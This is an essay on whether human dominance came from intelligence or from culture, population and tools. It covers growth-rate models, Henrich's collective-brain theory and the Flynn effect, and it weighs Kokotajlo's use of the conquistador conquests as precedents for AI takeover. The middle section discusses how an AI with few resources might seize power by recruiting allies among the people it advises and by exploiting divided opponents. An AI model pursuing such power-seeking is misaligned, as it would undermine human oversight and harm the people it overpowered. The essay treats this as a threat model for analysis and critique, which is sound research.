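In the preferred model, farming economies grew about 250 times as fast as foraging ones, and industry grew about 140 times as fast as farming. Bostrom instead measures how long the human economy took to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level. This took about a million years in early prehistory and two centuries by 5000 BC, and it takes 90 minutes today. That is an increase in speed of nearly six billion times, but much of it arises because a larger economy adds more each year even at the same percentage growth rate.

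The figures for foragers rest on very little data. Before 10,000 BC, Hanson used just two population estimates, about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million some 750,000 years ago. He assumed that income stayed near subsistence, so the foragers' doubling time is really a doubling time for population. His foraging period also begins when brains were much smaller, so biology was much less constant over that period than during the later change from farming to industry.

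The industrial figure has problems too. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of nearly 12% a year. Hanson's model describes the present as a mixture of farming and industrial growth, with industry becoming the larger part around 2020. But the world economy has kept growing at about 3% a year instead of moving towards the higher rate.

Hanson also considered what would happen if growth sped up again by as much as it had before. His preferred model gives a new doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The simpler model gives anything from under three weeks to four years. The two models fit the past almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%, so we can't tell from the historical data which forecast to trust. A commenter on the forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had built a mathematical model of this kind, thought the data were so poor that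 advanced mathematics might offer no more insight than informal argument. Bostrom also places little weight on the pattern.

Even so, growth clearly became much faster over the last few thousand years without any known matching improvement in brains. Hanson suggests, on what he says is weak evidence, that industry may have grown faster because specialists had found a better way to share what they knew. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double.

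### The collective brain

Anthropologists have a more detailed theory of how ability can grow without better brains. Its supporters argue that a society's technology depends on how many people learn from one another, and they call this network of learners a collective brain. Henrich (2004) modeled the idea mathematically in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*.

Imagine a group in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled toolmaker. Most people do worse than the person they copy, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. In a larger group, the best attempt is likely to be better. Henrich calculated how average skill changes from one generation to the next:

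Δz = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

- Δz is the change in average skill.
- α (alpha) is the copying loss, or how far a typical copy falls short of the original.
- β (beta) measures how widely people's attempts vary. Greater variation makes an unusually good attempt more likely.
- N is the number of people who learn from one another, and ln N is its natural logarithm.
- 0.577 is a mathematical constant that comes from the shape of the curve Henrich assumed for people's attempts.

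Skill improves if the second term is larger than the copying loss, which happens when N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). The ratio α/β therefore measures how hard a skill is to pass on, and each increase of 1 in the ratio multiplies the number of learners needed by e, or about 2.7.

| Difficulty (α/β) | Learners needed to keep the skill |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 80 |
| 6 | about 230 |
| 7 | about 620 |
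| 8 | about 1,700 |
| 9 | about 4,600 |

Henrich developed the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tools. People on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and spear-throwers.

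The archaeological record suggests that the Tasmanians lost some of their technology. At a site called Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools about 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen about 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared some 500 years later. Henrich thinks the Tasmanians also gave up warm clothing and fishing, though he acknowledges a rival view that the old fish bones came from seals' stomachs.

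He estimates that about 800 Tasmanians could have taken part in learning a given craft. According to the formula, that is enough people to keep a skill of difficulty 7 but not one of difficulty 8. The model therefore explains how people could lose some complicated tools while continuing to improve simpler stone ones, as the Tasmanians did.

Climate seems a poor alternative explanation. The foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, lived in a similar or harsher climate, yet they had bows, nets, sewn clothing and barbed spears. Their population was at least twice as large, and they stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

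### Tests of the theory

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reject both the model and this account of Tasmania. They argue that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, not from the best toolmaker in the population. In simulations where everyone learned only from a parent, larger populations had no advantage. They add that a group could make up for the loss of its best toolmakers by practising more.

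Vaesen and colleagues also say that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. To make one, a person broke a long bone and rubbed the end against a rough surface. Tasmanians went on making baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which were all harder to make. If this is right, the Tasmanians lost an easy skill and kept difficult ones, the opposite of what the model predicts.

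In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply that people usually learn from their parents first and then copy someone better if they find one. Henrich's original paper had covered this case. If people copy the best toolmaker only a tenth of the time, skill changes a tenth as fast, but the number of learners needed stays the same. Population size stops mattering only when nobody ever copies the best toolmaker. Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and argued that little in the theory depended on it.

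Comparisons between societies give mixed results. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared fishing tools from ten Pacific island groups around the time of early European contact. The science writer Matt Ridley explains that they counted a stick for prying clams off a reef as one unit and a crab trap with a baited lever as 16, because the trap had 16 working parts. Islands with small populations had simpler tools. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found a similar relationship among 40 farming and herding groups.

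Vaesen and colleagues found eight tests that had also considered another possible cause, such as the risk of running out of food. Only two supported the theory, and both were studies of people who produced their own food. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) reports that several surveys of hunter-gatherers have found that risk predicts the complexity of tools better than population density does. People who face frequent shortages may need more specialised equipment.

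Henrich and colleagues object that such tests measure the wrong population. Their model depends on how many people exchange knowledge, and a small band in regular contact with its neighbours may belong to a large network. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test because researchers can seldom measure past contact between groups. Islands are useful for testing it partly because the sea limits that contact.

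Laboratory results conflict too. Henrich and colleagues cite several experiments in which larger or better-connected groups built up more skill. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) describes an experiment in which paper planes flew further over the generations only when each participant could learn from one earlier participant, rather than two or four. The larger groups produced better planes to copy, but having several people to learn from may have overwhelmed participants' working memory and made it harder to copy selectively.

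The evidence therefore supports the claim that some skills are too hard for a small, isolated group to maintain, but not the broader rule that more people produce better technology. If the paper-plane result holds up, it also suggests that the benefit of a larger network depends on how much its members can take in.

### Improvement without understanding

People in small villages, without books or laboratories, invented kayaks and fish traps whose workings are hard to explain even with modern science. They may have done this by keeping whatever worked slightly better, generation after generation, without knowing why.

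Researchers tested this idea with students in Lille, France, using a wheel that rolled down a sloping track one metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide in or out. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, then passed the last two designs and their results to the next student in the chain. After their attempts, the students predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

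The average wheel took about 29 seconds to reach the bottom by the end of the first student's turn, and about 25 seconds by the end of the fifth's. The best possible design would have taken about 23. But the students' understanding had not improved. The first students answered 4.6 of the ten questions correctly on average, and the fifth answered 4.5.

In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but the wheels improved at about the same rate. Most of the theories were wrong or incomplete, and some covered only one of the two factors that matter (how close the weights are to the centre and how well they balance). Students who inherited one of these partial theories understood that factor better but the other worse, because they mostly tried designs that fitted the theory.

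The experiment shows that a group can produce a good design without its members fully understanding why it works. Understanding still helped, because the students' intuitions about motion steered them away from many bad designs. An engineer who knew the relevant physics could have calculated a nearly perfect design without 25 attempts. Only two factors mattered in this task, and understanding might save far more attempts on a harder problem.

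### The Flynn effect

The evidence so far concerns what people make, but IQ tests can help show whether their thinking has also changed. Test publishers regularly reset the average score to 100, which hides any change over time, but researchers can measure it by giving the same people an old test and a new one. Using such comparisons, the political scientist James Flynn reported in 1984 that Americans had gained almost 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or about three points per decade. Researchers have since found rises in many other countries, and the pattern is now called the Flynn effect.

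A gain of three IQ points per decade adds up to 30 over a century. By today's standards, the average person of a century ago would score about 70, a level at which psychologists may consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability. Flynn thought this could not accurately describe the intelligence of people who ran farms, businesses and governments, so he concluded that the tests measured something narrower than intelligence.

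The gains were also uneven. Between 1947 and 2002, American children gained about 24 points on questions about what two things have in common, but only about two on arithmetic. Flynn argued that modern schooling and work had taught people to sort things into abstract categories. A modern child asked what dogs and rabbits have in common is likely to say that both are mammals. Someone in 1900 might have said that people use dogs to hunt rabbits, which shows practical knowledge but scores badly.

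Other researchers give more weight to practice with tests, or to better nutrition and health. If nutrition and health are responsible, people today may have the same genes as their great-grandparents but brains that work somewhat better, which would slightly weaken the third step in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Genetic change is an unlikely cause. In Norway, scores rose among men born up to the mid-1970s and fell among those born later, and economists found both trends even when comparing brothers.

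Krakauer distinguishes between general intelligence as a statistical pattern in test scores and as a real capacity that causes the pattern. The dispute over the Flynn effect is partly about whether that capacity, if it exists, has grown or people have just become better at certain kinds of question. In either case, the effect shows that upbringing and culture can move average scores by as much as two standard deviations. This weakens the case for using IQ as a fixed scale to compare people across history, let alone to compare people with machines.

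### Two opposite inferences

Both sides of the debate about AI can appeal to this history. One side can argue that raw intelligence matters little compared with accumulated knowledge and tools, because human power grew enormously while brains stayed much the same. If so, a more intelligent machine should add little unless it also has the laboratories, factories and organisations that people use to get things done. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as another tool in human hands.

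The other inference is that power grows through learning, copying and sharing, and that minds that do these things better could gain power much faster. Growth sped up when people found new ways to feed themselves and share knowledge, so it might speed up again if machines could learn in days what takes a person years.

Henrich's formula helps explain why the same history suggests both conclusions. He assumes that mental ability is the same throughout our species, so in his model, differences between societies come from the number of people who learn from one another. But the copying loss depends partly on the learner's mind. For a skill of difficulty 8, halving the copying loss would help as much as having 55 times as many learners. If the model is even roughly right, better learners could matter more than a much larger population.

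If every copy were identical to the original, α and β would both be zero, so nobody would lose a skill or improve one. Faster progress therefore requires new attempts and a way to recognise the good ones, as well as accurate copying. A digital system might be able to copy what it has learned exactly and still try variations, but we can't infer from the history of human technology how much it would gain from doing so.

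The 35,000-fold gap in energy use between modern people and their ancestors shows how much people can gain from larger populations, knowledge and tools. Because the brains of the two groups are roughly the same, the comparison can't be used to estimate what a more capable mind could achieve with the same resources.

Separating the two inferences would require comparing different minds that have the same tools. Redwood's observation that the best AI researchers achieve much more than the median researcher is a start, since both have access to much the same published knowledge. But researchers may also differ in funding, colleagues and experience, and the comparison includes only humans.

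AI systems would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could repeat something like the wheel experiment on a harder problem, comparing chains of weaker systems with chains of stronger ones, all given the same tools and number of attempts. If accumulated results matter much more than raw ability, the weaker chains should end up close to the stronger ones. If more capable minds also accumulate results faster, the stronger chains should pull further ahead with each generation, at least until they approach the best possible solution.

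The result would probably depend on the field. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much valuable knowledge comes from experiments on people or organisations, such as drug trials and economic policies, and that society will not allow AI to run these at unlimited speed. Even a faster mind running a drug trial would have to wait for patients to recover. Speed would be a much greater advantage in mathematics and programming, where a machine can often check an idea within seconds. Comparing progress in these two kinds of field would show how much the accumulation of knowledge depends on minds rather than on outside delays.

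## What happened when human groups with unequal means met?

Modern people never met Ice Age foragers, but other human groups with very different tools have met, and one sometimes conquered the other within a few years. Several writers on AI use these conquests to argue that a small advantage can be decisive. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, made the fullest case in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). He used the examples of three commanders from Spain and Portugal to argue that an AI starting in one laboratory, with little money and no army, would not need almost godlike technology to overpower everyone else.

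| | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Aztec Empire, several million people | Inca Empire, larger than the Aztec | Main ports of the Indian Ocean |
| European force | about 500 men at first | 168 men at first | usually about 1,000 men |
| Time taken | 1519 to 1521 | 1532 to 1572, though he seized the emperor at once | 1506 to 1513 |
| Epidemic | Smallpox from 1520 | Smallpox before he arrived | None |

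Cortés took the Aztec emperor, Moctezuma, hostage in his own palace and governed the capital, Tenochtitlan, through him. Pizarro promised to come in peace and then ambushed the Inca emperor, Atahualpa, at their meeting. Albuquerque left the surrounding empires in place and seized ports so that Portugal could control the trade between Asia and Europe.

### Weapons and experience

Steel armour, horses and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and the Incas, but Kokotajlo doesn't think they were enough to explain the Spanish conquests. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk from June 2020, he pointed out that Spanish guns took two minutes to reload. Many of Cortés's men also swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and Cortés's force was nearly wiped out several times.

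Critics think Kokotajlo understates the difference, since the Aztecs had no steel or cavalry. On the way to Tenochtitlan, Cortés's men won seven battles against forces 5 to 50 times as large. Kokotajlo answers that he was describing how the advantage would have looked on paper, and that the advantages an AI might give an army, such as better drones and targeting software, could look just as minor beforehand. That is a fair warning about forecasts, but it means "modest" describes what an observer would have expected, and the real advantage in battle may have been large.

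Kokotajlo also asks what would have happened if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better. He guesses that they would have lacked the invaders' skill in strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent about a century building forts along the African coast. The Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with invaders from overseas.

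To apply this to AI, he has to replace experience with intelligence. No AI will have practised taking over the world, but he suggests that greater intelligence might bring the same benefits. It might, but the conquests can't confirm this, because the invaders were no more intelligent than the people they conquered. The two sides differed in weapons, experience, exposure to disease and political circumstances, and nothing in the record points to a difference in inborn ability.

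Other writers make the same substitution without discussing it. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* describes how Pizarro exploited a civil war and a population weakened by disease, and draws a lesson about what a "small, cognitively superior system" could do. Transformer's *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares a conflict with superintelligent AI to the Aztecs facing guns. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI about as clever as a "moderately genius human" would outcompete us, because it could copy itself almost instantly, think faster and work around the clock. Those advantages in numbers and speed would be closer to what decided the conquests than a better quality of mind would be.

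### Allies and civil war

Cortés took Tenochtitlan in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous allies, against an Aztec force of between 80,000 and 300,000. The two sides in the final siege were therefore of roughly similar size. The odds were something like 10,000 to one only if we compare the 500 Spaniards who landed in 1519 with the whole empire.

Many of these allies came from Tlaxcala, a state surrounded by Aztec territory that had fought the Aztecs on and off for generations. The Tlaxcalans first fought the Spaniards and then joined them. Commenters on Kokotajlo's talk point out that the peoples of the region were already looking for allies against one another, and especially against whoever was strongest. The Tlaxcalans could have seen the war as a chance to use 500 well-armed foreigners against an old enemy. Tlaxcala received better treatment than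 its neighbours afterwards, although Spain broke its treaties and eventually ruled the whole region.

Kokotajlo treats the alliances as part of his case. He describes conquest as persuading people to obey, with each victory bringing new allies for the next battle, and suggests that an AI could likewise gain power through the people it advises. He also notes that the invaders succeeded while fighting among themselves. Cortés's expedition was illegal, and he had to defeat a larger Spanish force that came to arrest him.

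This account explains the victories better than weapons alone do, but it implies that they depended on the other side's politics. The Inca Empire was just emerging from a civil war when Pizarro arrived, and he later ruled through Manco Inca, a member of the royal family. When Manco rebelled, his forces destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, so the Spaniards' weapons clearly had not made them unbeatable. But he failed to retake the capital and gave up as his followers' loyalty faded.

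### Smallpox

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, objects in the comments on the AI Impacts post that disease mattered more than weapons or strategy. Europeans had lived with smallpox and measles for centuries and many were immune, but nobody in the Americas was. Barnett quotes the geographer Jared Diamond, who writes that smallpox spread overland from Spanish settlements and reached the Inca court in about 1526. The emperor, Huayna Capac, died of it along with most of his courtiers, and so did his chosen heir soon afterwards. Atahualpa and his brother then fought over the throne, so the epidemic led to the civil war that helped Pizarro.

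In Mexico, Cortés ruled through Moctezuma for months before smallpox arrived. That rule ended in 1520, when the people of Tenochtitlan rose up and drove the Spaniards out, killing many of them. According to Macmillan's textbook account, *The Fall of the Aztecs*, smallpox then swept through the city and killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitlahuac, within months. Cortés captured the city the following year. By then he also had far more allies, so we can't tell from this case whether he would have won without the epidemic.

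Kokotajlo replies that if a small force can defeat a population 10,000 times its size, and disease had killed 90% of that population, the force still defeated one 1,000 times its size. Barnett answers that losing most of its people weakens a society by more than the drop in numbers, because officials and commanders die, survivors are ill or caring for relatives, and nobody brings in the harvest. Barnett's argument is stronger, though the death toll in Mexico by 1521 was probably closer to half the population than to 90%. The disease also killed many of Cortés's allies, but it largely spared the Spaniards, which made them more important within their own coalition.

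Europeans conquered most of Africa only in the late nineteenth century, when they had quinine to treat malaria. In earlier centuries, disease had killed European newcomers in large numbers. Barnett takes this as evidence that immunity was decisive. Kokotajlo says it helps his case, because if disease kept Europeans out, Africa doesn't show that weapons and cunning were too weak for conquest. But the comparison with the Americas is rough, because many African states also differed in having iron weapons and horses.

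Albuquerque is Kokotajlo's best answer to Barnett, since Albuquerque had no help from an epidemic and some of his opponents had more cannons than he did. But his aims were much smaller. With better ships, he could attack one port at a time and never had to control the millions of people inland. Kokotajlo briefly limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew the qualification after reading three history books. The evidence from the Americas still supports his narrower conclusion better.

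### Expeditions that failed

Anyone who picks precedents because they succeeded will overestimate how often such attempts succeed. Kokotajlo denies that he chose his cases this way. He knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted he would find a similar story from the same period, and found Albuquerque after about 20 minutes of searching. He argues that three such conquerors from one small region within a few decades can't be a coincidence. This is good evidence that Spain and Portugal had a real advantage, but a search for conquerors was unlikely to turn up people who failed.

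When asked about failures at his talk, Kokotajlo estimated that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. He added that there were no other empires like the Aztec and the Inca to attack. The Spaniards therefore succeeded in two of two attempts if we count empires, but by his estimate in only two of 8 to 14 (14% to 25%) if we count expeditions.

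Some failures involved the same people and weapons as the successes. Hernando de Soto had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru. In 1539 he landed in Florida with about 600 men to look for another rich empire. He died on the expedition, only about half of his men survived, and they conquered nothing. In 1553 the Mapuche of Chile killed Pedro de Valdivia, who had also served under Pizarro, and they kept much of their land until the nineteenth century. No single ruler controlled either region, so capturing one leader didn't bring the rest under Spanish command.

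Kokotajlo concludes only that such conquests are "occasionally possible". Two or three successes are enough to show that, but they can't show how likely a similar attempt would be to succeed. The failures suggest that a small force could take over a centralised state with resentful subjects more easily than a large territory with many independent leaders. Whether today's world is more like the Inca Empire or southern Chile depends on human institutions, so knowing how intelligent an AI is would not answer that question.

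### The replacement of the Neanderthals

The conquerors and the conquered belonged to the same species and had the same kind of mind. Neanderthals, who lived in Europe and western Asia before modern humans arrived, are more likely to have had different minds. Their brains were about as large as ours, or slightly larger. They also had children with modern humans, and people whose ancestors lived outside Africa still get roughly 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. The two groups overlapped for perhaps 10,000 to 15,000 years, and the Neanderthals had disappeared by about 38,000 years ago.

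A popular explanation is that modern humans were cleverer than the Neanderthals they replaced, perhaps because they had better language or could think in symbols. Around the time of the replacement and over the next 10,000 years, art became much more common in Europe, tools grew more complex, and population density rose two- to tenfold in many places. But skulls and genes have provided no clear evidence of a mental difference, and in the Levant, at the eastern end of the Mediterranean, the two groups' tools were indistinguishable before the replacement. The full set of new tools and art did not appear in Siberia, East Asia and Australia until 10,000 to 20,000 years later. The cultural change may therefore have been a result of the two groups meeting, not the cause of the replacement.

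Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, asked whether modern humans needed any advantage to replace Neanderthals. Their model gives neither species an advantage. It starts with bands of Neanderthals in Europe and bands of modern humans in Africa. At each step, one randomly chosen band dies out, and a copy of another randomly chosen band from the same region takes its place. Occasionally a band from Africa moves to Europe and may fill a gap there.

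The Neanderthals always disappear in the end, because more modern humans can arrive from Africa if those in Europe die out, but nobody can replace the Neanderthals. With 100 bands in Europe, the descendants of a single newly settled band have a 1% chance of eventually taking over the continent. If 500 such bands settled one after another, the chance that all would fail is less than 1%.

Kolodny and Feldman also let Neanderthals migrate into Africa. If bands from both regions are equally likely to migrate, the odds in favour of modern humans are roughly the square of the ratio between the two populations, so a population ten times as large gives odds approaching 100 to 1. At that population ratio, the two species had equal chances only if a Neanderthal band was about 100 times as likely to migrate as a modern human band. The model can also fit an overlap of 12,000 years. If Europe supported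 5,000 people in bands of 50, an overlap that long would be implausible only if a typical territory changed hands less than once every 500 years or so.

Even if Neanderthals had been slightly better at surviving and reproducing, they would probably still have disappeared, because chance outweighs small advantages in small populations. So the survivors were not necessarily the more capable species.

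The model shows that an advantage was unnecessary but doesn't rule one out. It assumes that Africa had more people and that migration ran mostly out of Africa, and an advantage could have helped to cause both. It also assumes that the two species competed for the same territory. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient* drops that assumption and finds that inbreeding, chance and other problems of very small populations might have ended the Neanderthals even without competition. In *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, modern humans absorb the Neanderthals through repeated small immigrations, and none of these models requires a difference in intelligence.

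### Inferring an advantage from a victory

Kokotajlo once considered using the conquests to quantify the Spaniards' advantage, but gave up the idea after agreeing with an objection from a commenter on the talk. Judging by their equipment, he would have expected the Spaniards to beat a force about ten times their size, but they defeated empires about 10,000 times their size, so their advantage might have been 1,000 times greater than it looked. The commenter objected that if each conquest helps with the next, the final result depends mainly on how many people there are to conquer. The commenter added that the richest people in the world are not a million times cleverer or harder-working than average.

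Equally capable invaders can win very different victories, depending on how many allies they can recruit. A force of 500 that grew by half after each campaign, because it gained more allies than it lost soldiers, would number about 97,000 after 13 campaigns. On an island with only 5,000 possible recruits, the same force would stop growing after six campaigns, and its victory would look far less impressive.

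The conquests and the replacement of the Neanderthals show that a group can prevail with little advantage when its opponents are divided or sick, and perhaps with none when more of its members keep arriving. The size of an intelligence gap therefore can't be inferred from a complete victory.

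## Should people with tools count as superintelligent?

Comparing people with AI requires deciding what to count on the human side. We could test a person alone, with pencil and paper, with the internet, or with the AI itself. In judging how well Cortés's men fought, we would count their swords, horses and allies. If we count enough technology on the human side, people might already be superintelligent, and no machine could get far ahead of them.

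The economist Brad DeLong writes in *What Is Man That Thou Art Mindful of Him?* that we don't need to build superintelligence "because we did it already", in the form of humanity's collective brain. Narayanan and Kapoor express a similar idea when they compare modern people with their ancestors. Anyone who credits human intelligence with everything humanity has built needs a reason to count tools as part of a mind.

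### Otto's notebook

The best-known argument for counting a tool as part of a person's thinking comes from the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998). *The extended mind* starts with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape in one's head takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Turning it with a button takes about 300, including the time to choose the button, and players often press it just to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player whose brain implant turns shapes as fast as the button does. The implant's work would seem to be part of the player's thinking, and they argue that the button's work is too, because it is the same work.

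Clark and Chalmers's main example concerns memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her. If he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have gone there instead, although nothing inside his head would have been different.

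One objection is that the mind is the package of abilities a person can use anywhere, while a notebook can get lost. Clark and Chalmers agree that this package is worth studying but deny that it marks the boundary of the mind. Inga loses access to her memory when she is asleep or drunk, but nobody says her beliefs have vanished.

Adams and Aizawa raise a more serious objection in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*. They argue that supporters of the extended mind notice that a tool interacts closely with a thinker and wrongly conclude that the tool is part of the thinker. Nerve cells make muscles contract, for example, but they aren't part of the muscles. Piredda (2017) lists this "coupling-constitution fallacy" as one of the two main criticisms of the extended mind. The other is that its supporters have no test for what makes a process mental.

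Adams and Aizawa suggest such a test, which is that mental processes must involve representations that have meaning without any social convention. The words in Otto's notebook fail this test because they mean something only by agreement among English speakers. Adams and Aizawa also argue that brains process information differently from electronic devices. Their evidence is that only brains can handle language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars. Computers now do all three, so these examples no longer show a difference, though computers may still work on different principles from brains.

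The muscle example shows that close interaction isn't enough to make something mental. But Clark and Chalmers also require the notebook to play the same part in Otto's life as memory plays in Inga's. Whether that is enough remains in dispute, and watching Otto wouldn't settle it. The dispute matters less for measuring a gap than it might seem, because Otto reaches the museum with his notebook and might not without it, whether we call the notebook part of his mind or a useful object.

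### From notebooks to AI

Clark and Chalmers considered the notebook a clear case because Otto consults it constantly, can easily get at its contents, and automatically trusts what he finds there. He also accepted each fact when he wrote it down, though they were less sure that this is necessary. They thought the internet would fail several of these conditions for most people.

Someone who asks a language model about everything and believes every answer would meet the first three. But people who check an AI's answers don't trust it automatically, so the more carefully they supervise it, the weaker the case for calling it part of their minds. This makes it awkward to claim both that AI extends human intelligence and that humans examine its answers critically.

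Clark and Chalmers also allow that one thinker can be part of another's mind, as when a waiter remembers a regular customer's favourite meals. By the same reasoning, a person who supplies a missing fact when an AI asks for it would be part of the AI's mind. The extended mind theory therefore gives us no reason to count the whole partnership between a person and an AI on the human side of the comparison.

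Krakauer argues that testing an AI without its usual tools is like measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write, and that we should test people with their usual tools too. This argument does not depend on whether tools are part of the mind. It is a good argument about writing, because people who grew up with pen and paper have learned to think in ways that rely on them. Taking the paper away does not reveal what their minds would have been like if they had grown up without it.

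Krakauer adds that people's tools now include language models. That is a much bigger step, because an AI can sit an exam by itself and a pencil can't. A person who writes out a long multiplication in pencil has help but still earns every mark, whereas if they hand in an AI's essay, all the credit could belong to the AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless take this step when they deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who work with it. They argue that people can use tools and "subsume other intelligences into our own". They accept that a chess player with an engine can hardly do better than play the engine's moves, but they attribute this to speed, which they consider irrelevant to most work. Where speed matters, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic systems for the fast parts and leave people in charge of the whole.

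They also think that many real-world tasks, such as forecasting elections, involve so much chance that skilled people are already close to the best possible result. An AI couldn't get far ahead of people at these tasks, even people working without it. The small gap would come from the limit on how well anyone can do the task, so it would be weak evidence of how intelligent the people or the AI are.

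### Measuring against the present

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) argued that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligent under his definition, an early version of the one in his book. He wrote that they are not intellects and that they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For instance, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

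The point about performance is stronger. Bostrom's definition allows a superintelligence to be a network of computers, and it isn't obvious why a network of computers can be an intellect when a network of people can't. But groups do have trouble responding quickly. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee may step in, but no faster than a person acting alone. Any cleverness the company showed was in the rules and staffing it settled months or years earlier.

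In his 2014 book, Bostrom allowed for a collective superintelligence, but he set the threshold relative to the early twenty-first century. Such a system would have to vastly outperform every group and every other thinking system of that time across many very general domains. He granted that humanity's collective intelligence today might be approaching superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene, the period of ice ages that ended about 11,700 years ago. But people with today's tools can't be superintelligent under his definition, because they can't vastly outperform themselves.

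That may look like a trick of wording. If something important happens when a mind reaches a certain level, it ought to happen whenever anything reaches that level, including a company, and whatever the date. The objection is fair for effects that depend on ability alone, such as being able to prove a particular theorem. But other effects depend on who else is around. An AI built in 2100 that could outthink everyone alive in 2014, but not the people of its own day, would have no special power over its contemporaries. Questions about power should therefore compare the AI with people living when it arrives, and a threshold tied to the early twenty-first century will fit less well if its arrival is several decades away.

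### The 2010 baseline

Genewein and colleagues face the same problem in their definition of superintelligence. Better technology, education and textbooks make people more capable, so a standard based on human performance keeps rising. In the extreme case, people could "reach" superintelligence on any task by building a superintelligent machine and asking it to do the task. Genewein and colleagues say this is clearly against the spirit of the term.

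Their remedy is a frozen baseline, a human standard fixed to the technology of a stated year. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on a single problem with the technology and culture of 2010. To count as superintelligent, a system must reliably do better than such a group and should need perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

Suppose that there are 30,000 experts. Over ten years they put in 300,000 person-years of work, and the machine has to produce at least as good a result within one year. If it needed the same amount of thinking as the experts, and if the work divided perfectly, it could meet the deadline in any of these ways:

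| Copies working at once | Speed of each copy compared with a person |
|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 times as fast |
| 1,000 | 300 times as fast |
| 30,000 | 10 times as fast |
| 300,000 | the same |

A system with better ideas might need far less thinking than the experts. The 300,000 person-years therefore measure the human work that the system replaces, and don't show whether it succeeded through speed, numbers or quality. Some problems, such as those that require long medical trials, can't be solved within a year, however fast the system is.

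The baseline does rule out building a superintelligence first. Genewein and colleagues judge that their imaginary experts could not build one in the time allowed, and history supports this judgment. In the ten years after 2010, the world's AI researchers got as far as GPT-3, an early language model, even though their computers kept improving.

Nobody can run this contest, because it would require 30,000 experts with no knowledge from after 2010. Genewein and colleagues also count the group's performance as the best that people could hypothetically achieve, whether through one outstanding individual or a team of the ideal size, and real organisations fall short of that. The closest practical test would be to give an AI a problem that a large research field worked on throughout the 2010s and compare the results.

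Even that test would be flawed, because the AI could use discoveries made after the experts' time. For example, biologists developed CRISPR, a precise method for editing genes, in 2012. An AI that used CRISPR to solve a genetics problem might beat the experts of 2010 largely because it had a method they lacked. A fairer test would give the experts everything people know today except AI, or would use problems that depend little on recent discoveries.

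Richard Ngo's scale in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* also measures the human side in people and time. A "one-minute AGI" would beat most experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have one minute for each. The scale extends to groups, and Ngo usually thinks of superintelligence as a system that could beat all eight billion people working together for a year. That is about 27,000 times as many person-years as our 30,000 experts would put in. The standard still needs a rule about tools, because people who may use AI could ask the system itself for its answer.

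### When people add nothing

Genewein and colleagues also consider what they call the "human obsolescence" definition, which lets people use the AI. A system would count as superintelligent if it performed virtually the same alone as with a large group of people helping it.

This standard could be much harder to meet than the 2010 baseline. If the experts of 2010 scored 100 on some very broad test, an AI scored 1,000, and the AI with human help scored 1,100, the AI would be far ahead of the experts, but people wouldn't be obsolete because they would still add something. The definition is demanding only because it covers general intelligence. On single tasks, people are often obsolete. They add nothing to a pocket calculator's multiplication and almost nothing to a chess engine's moves.

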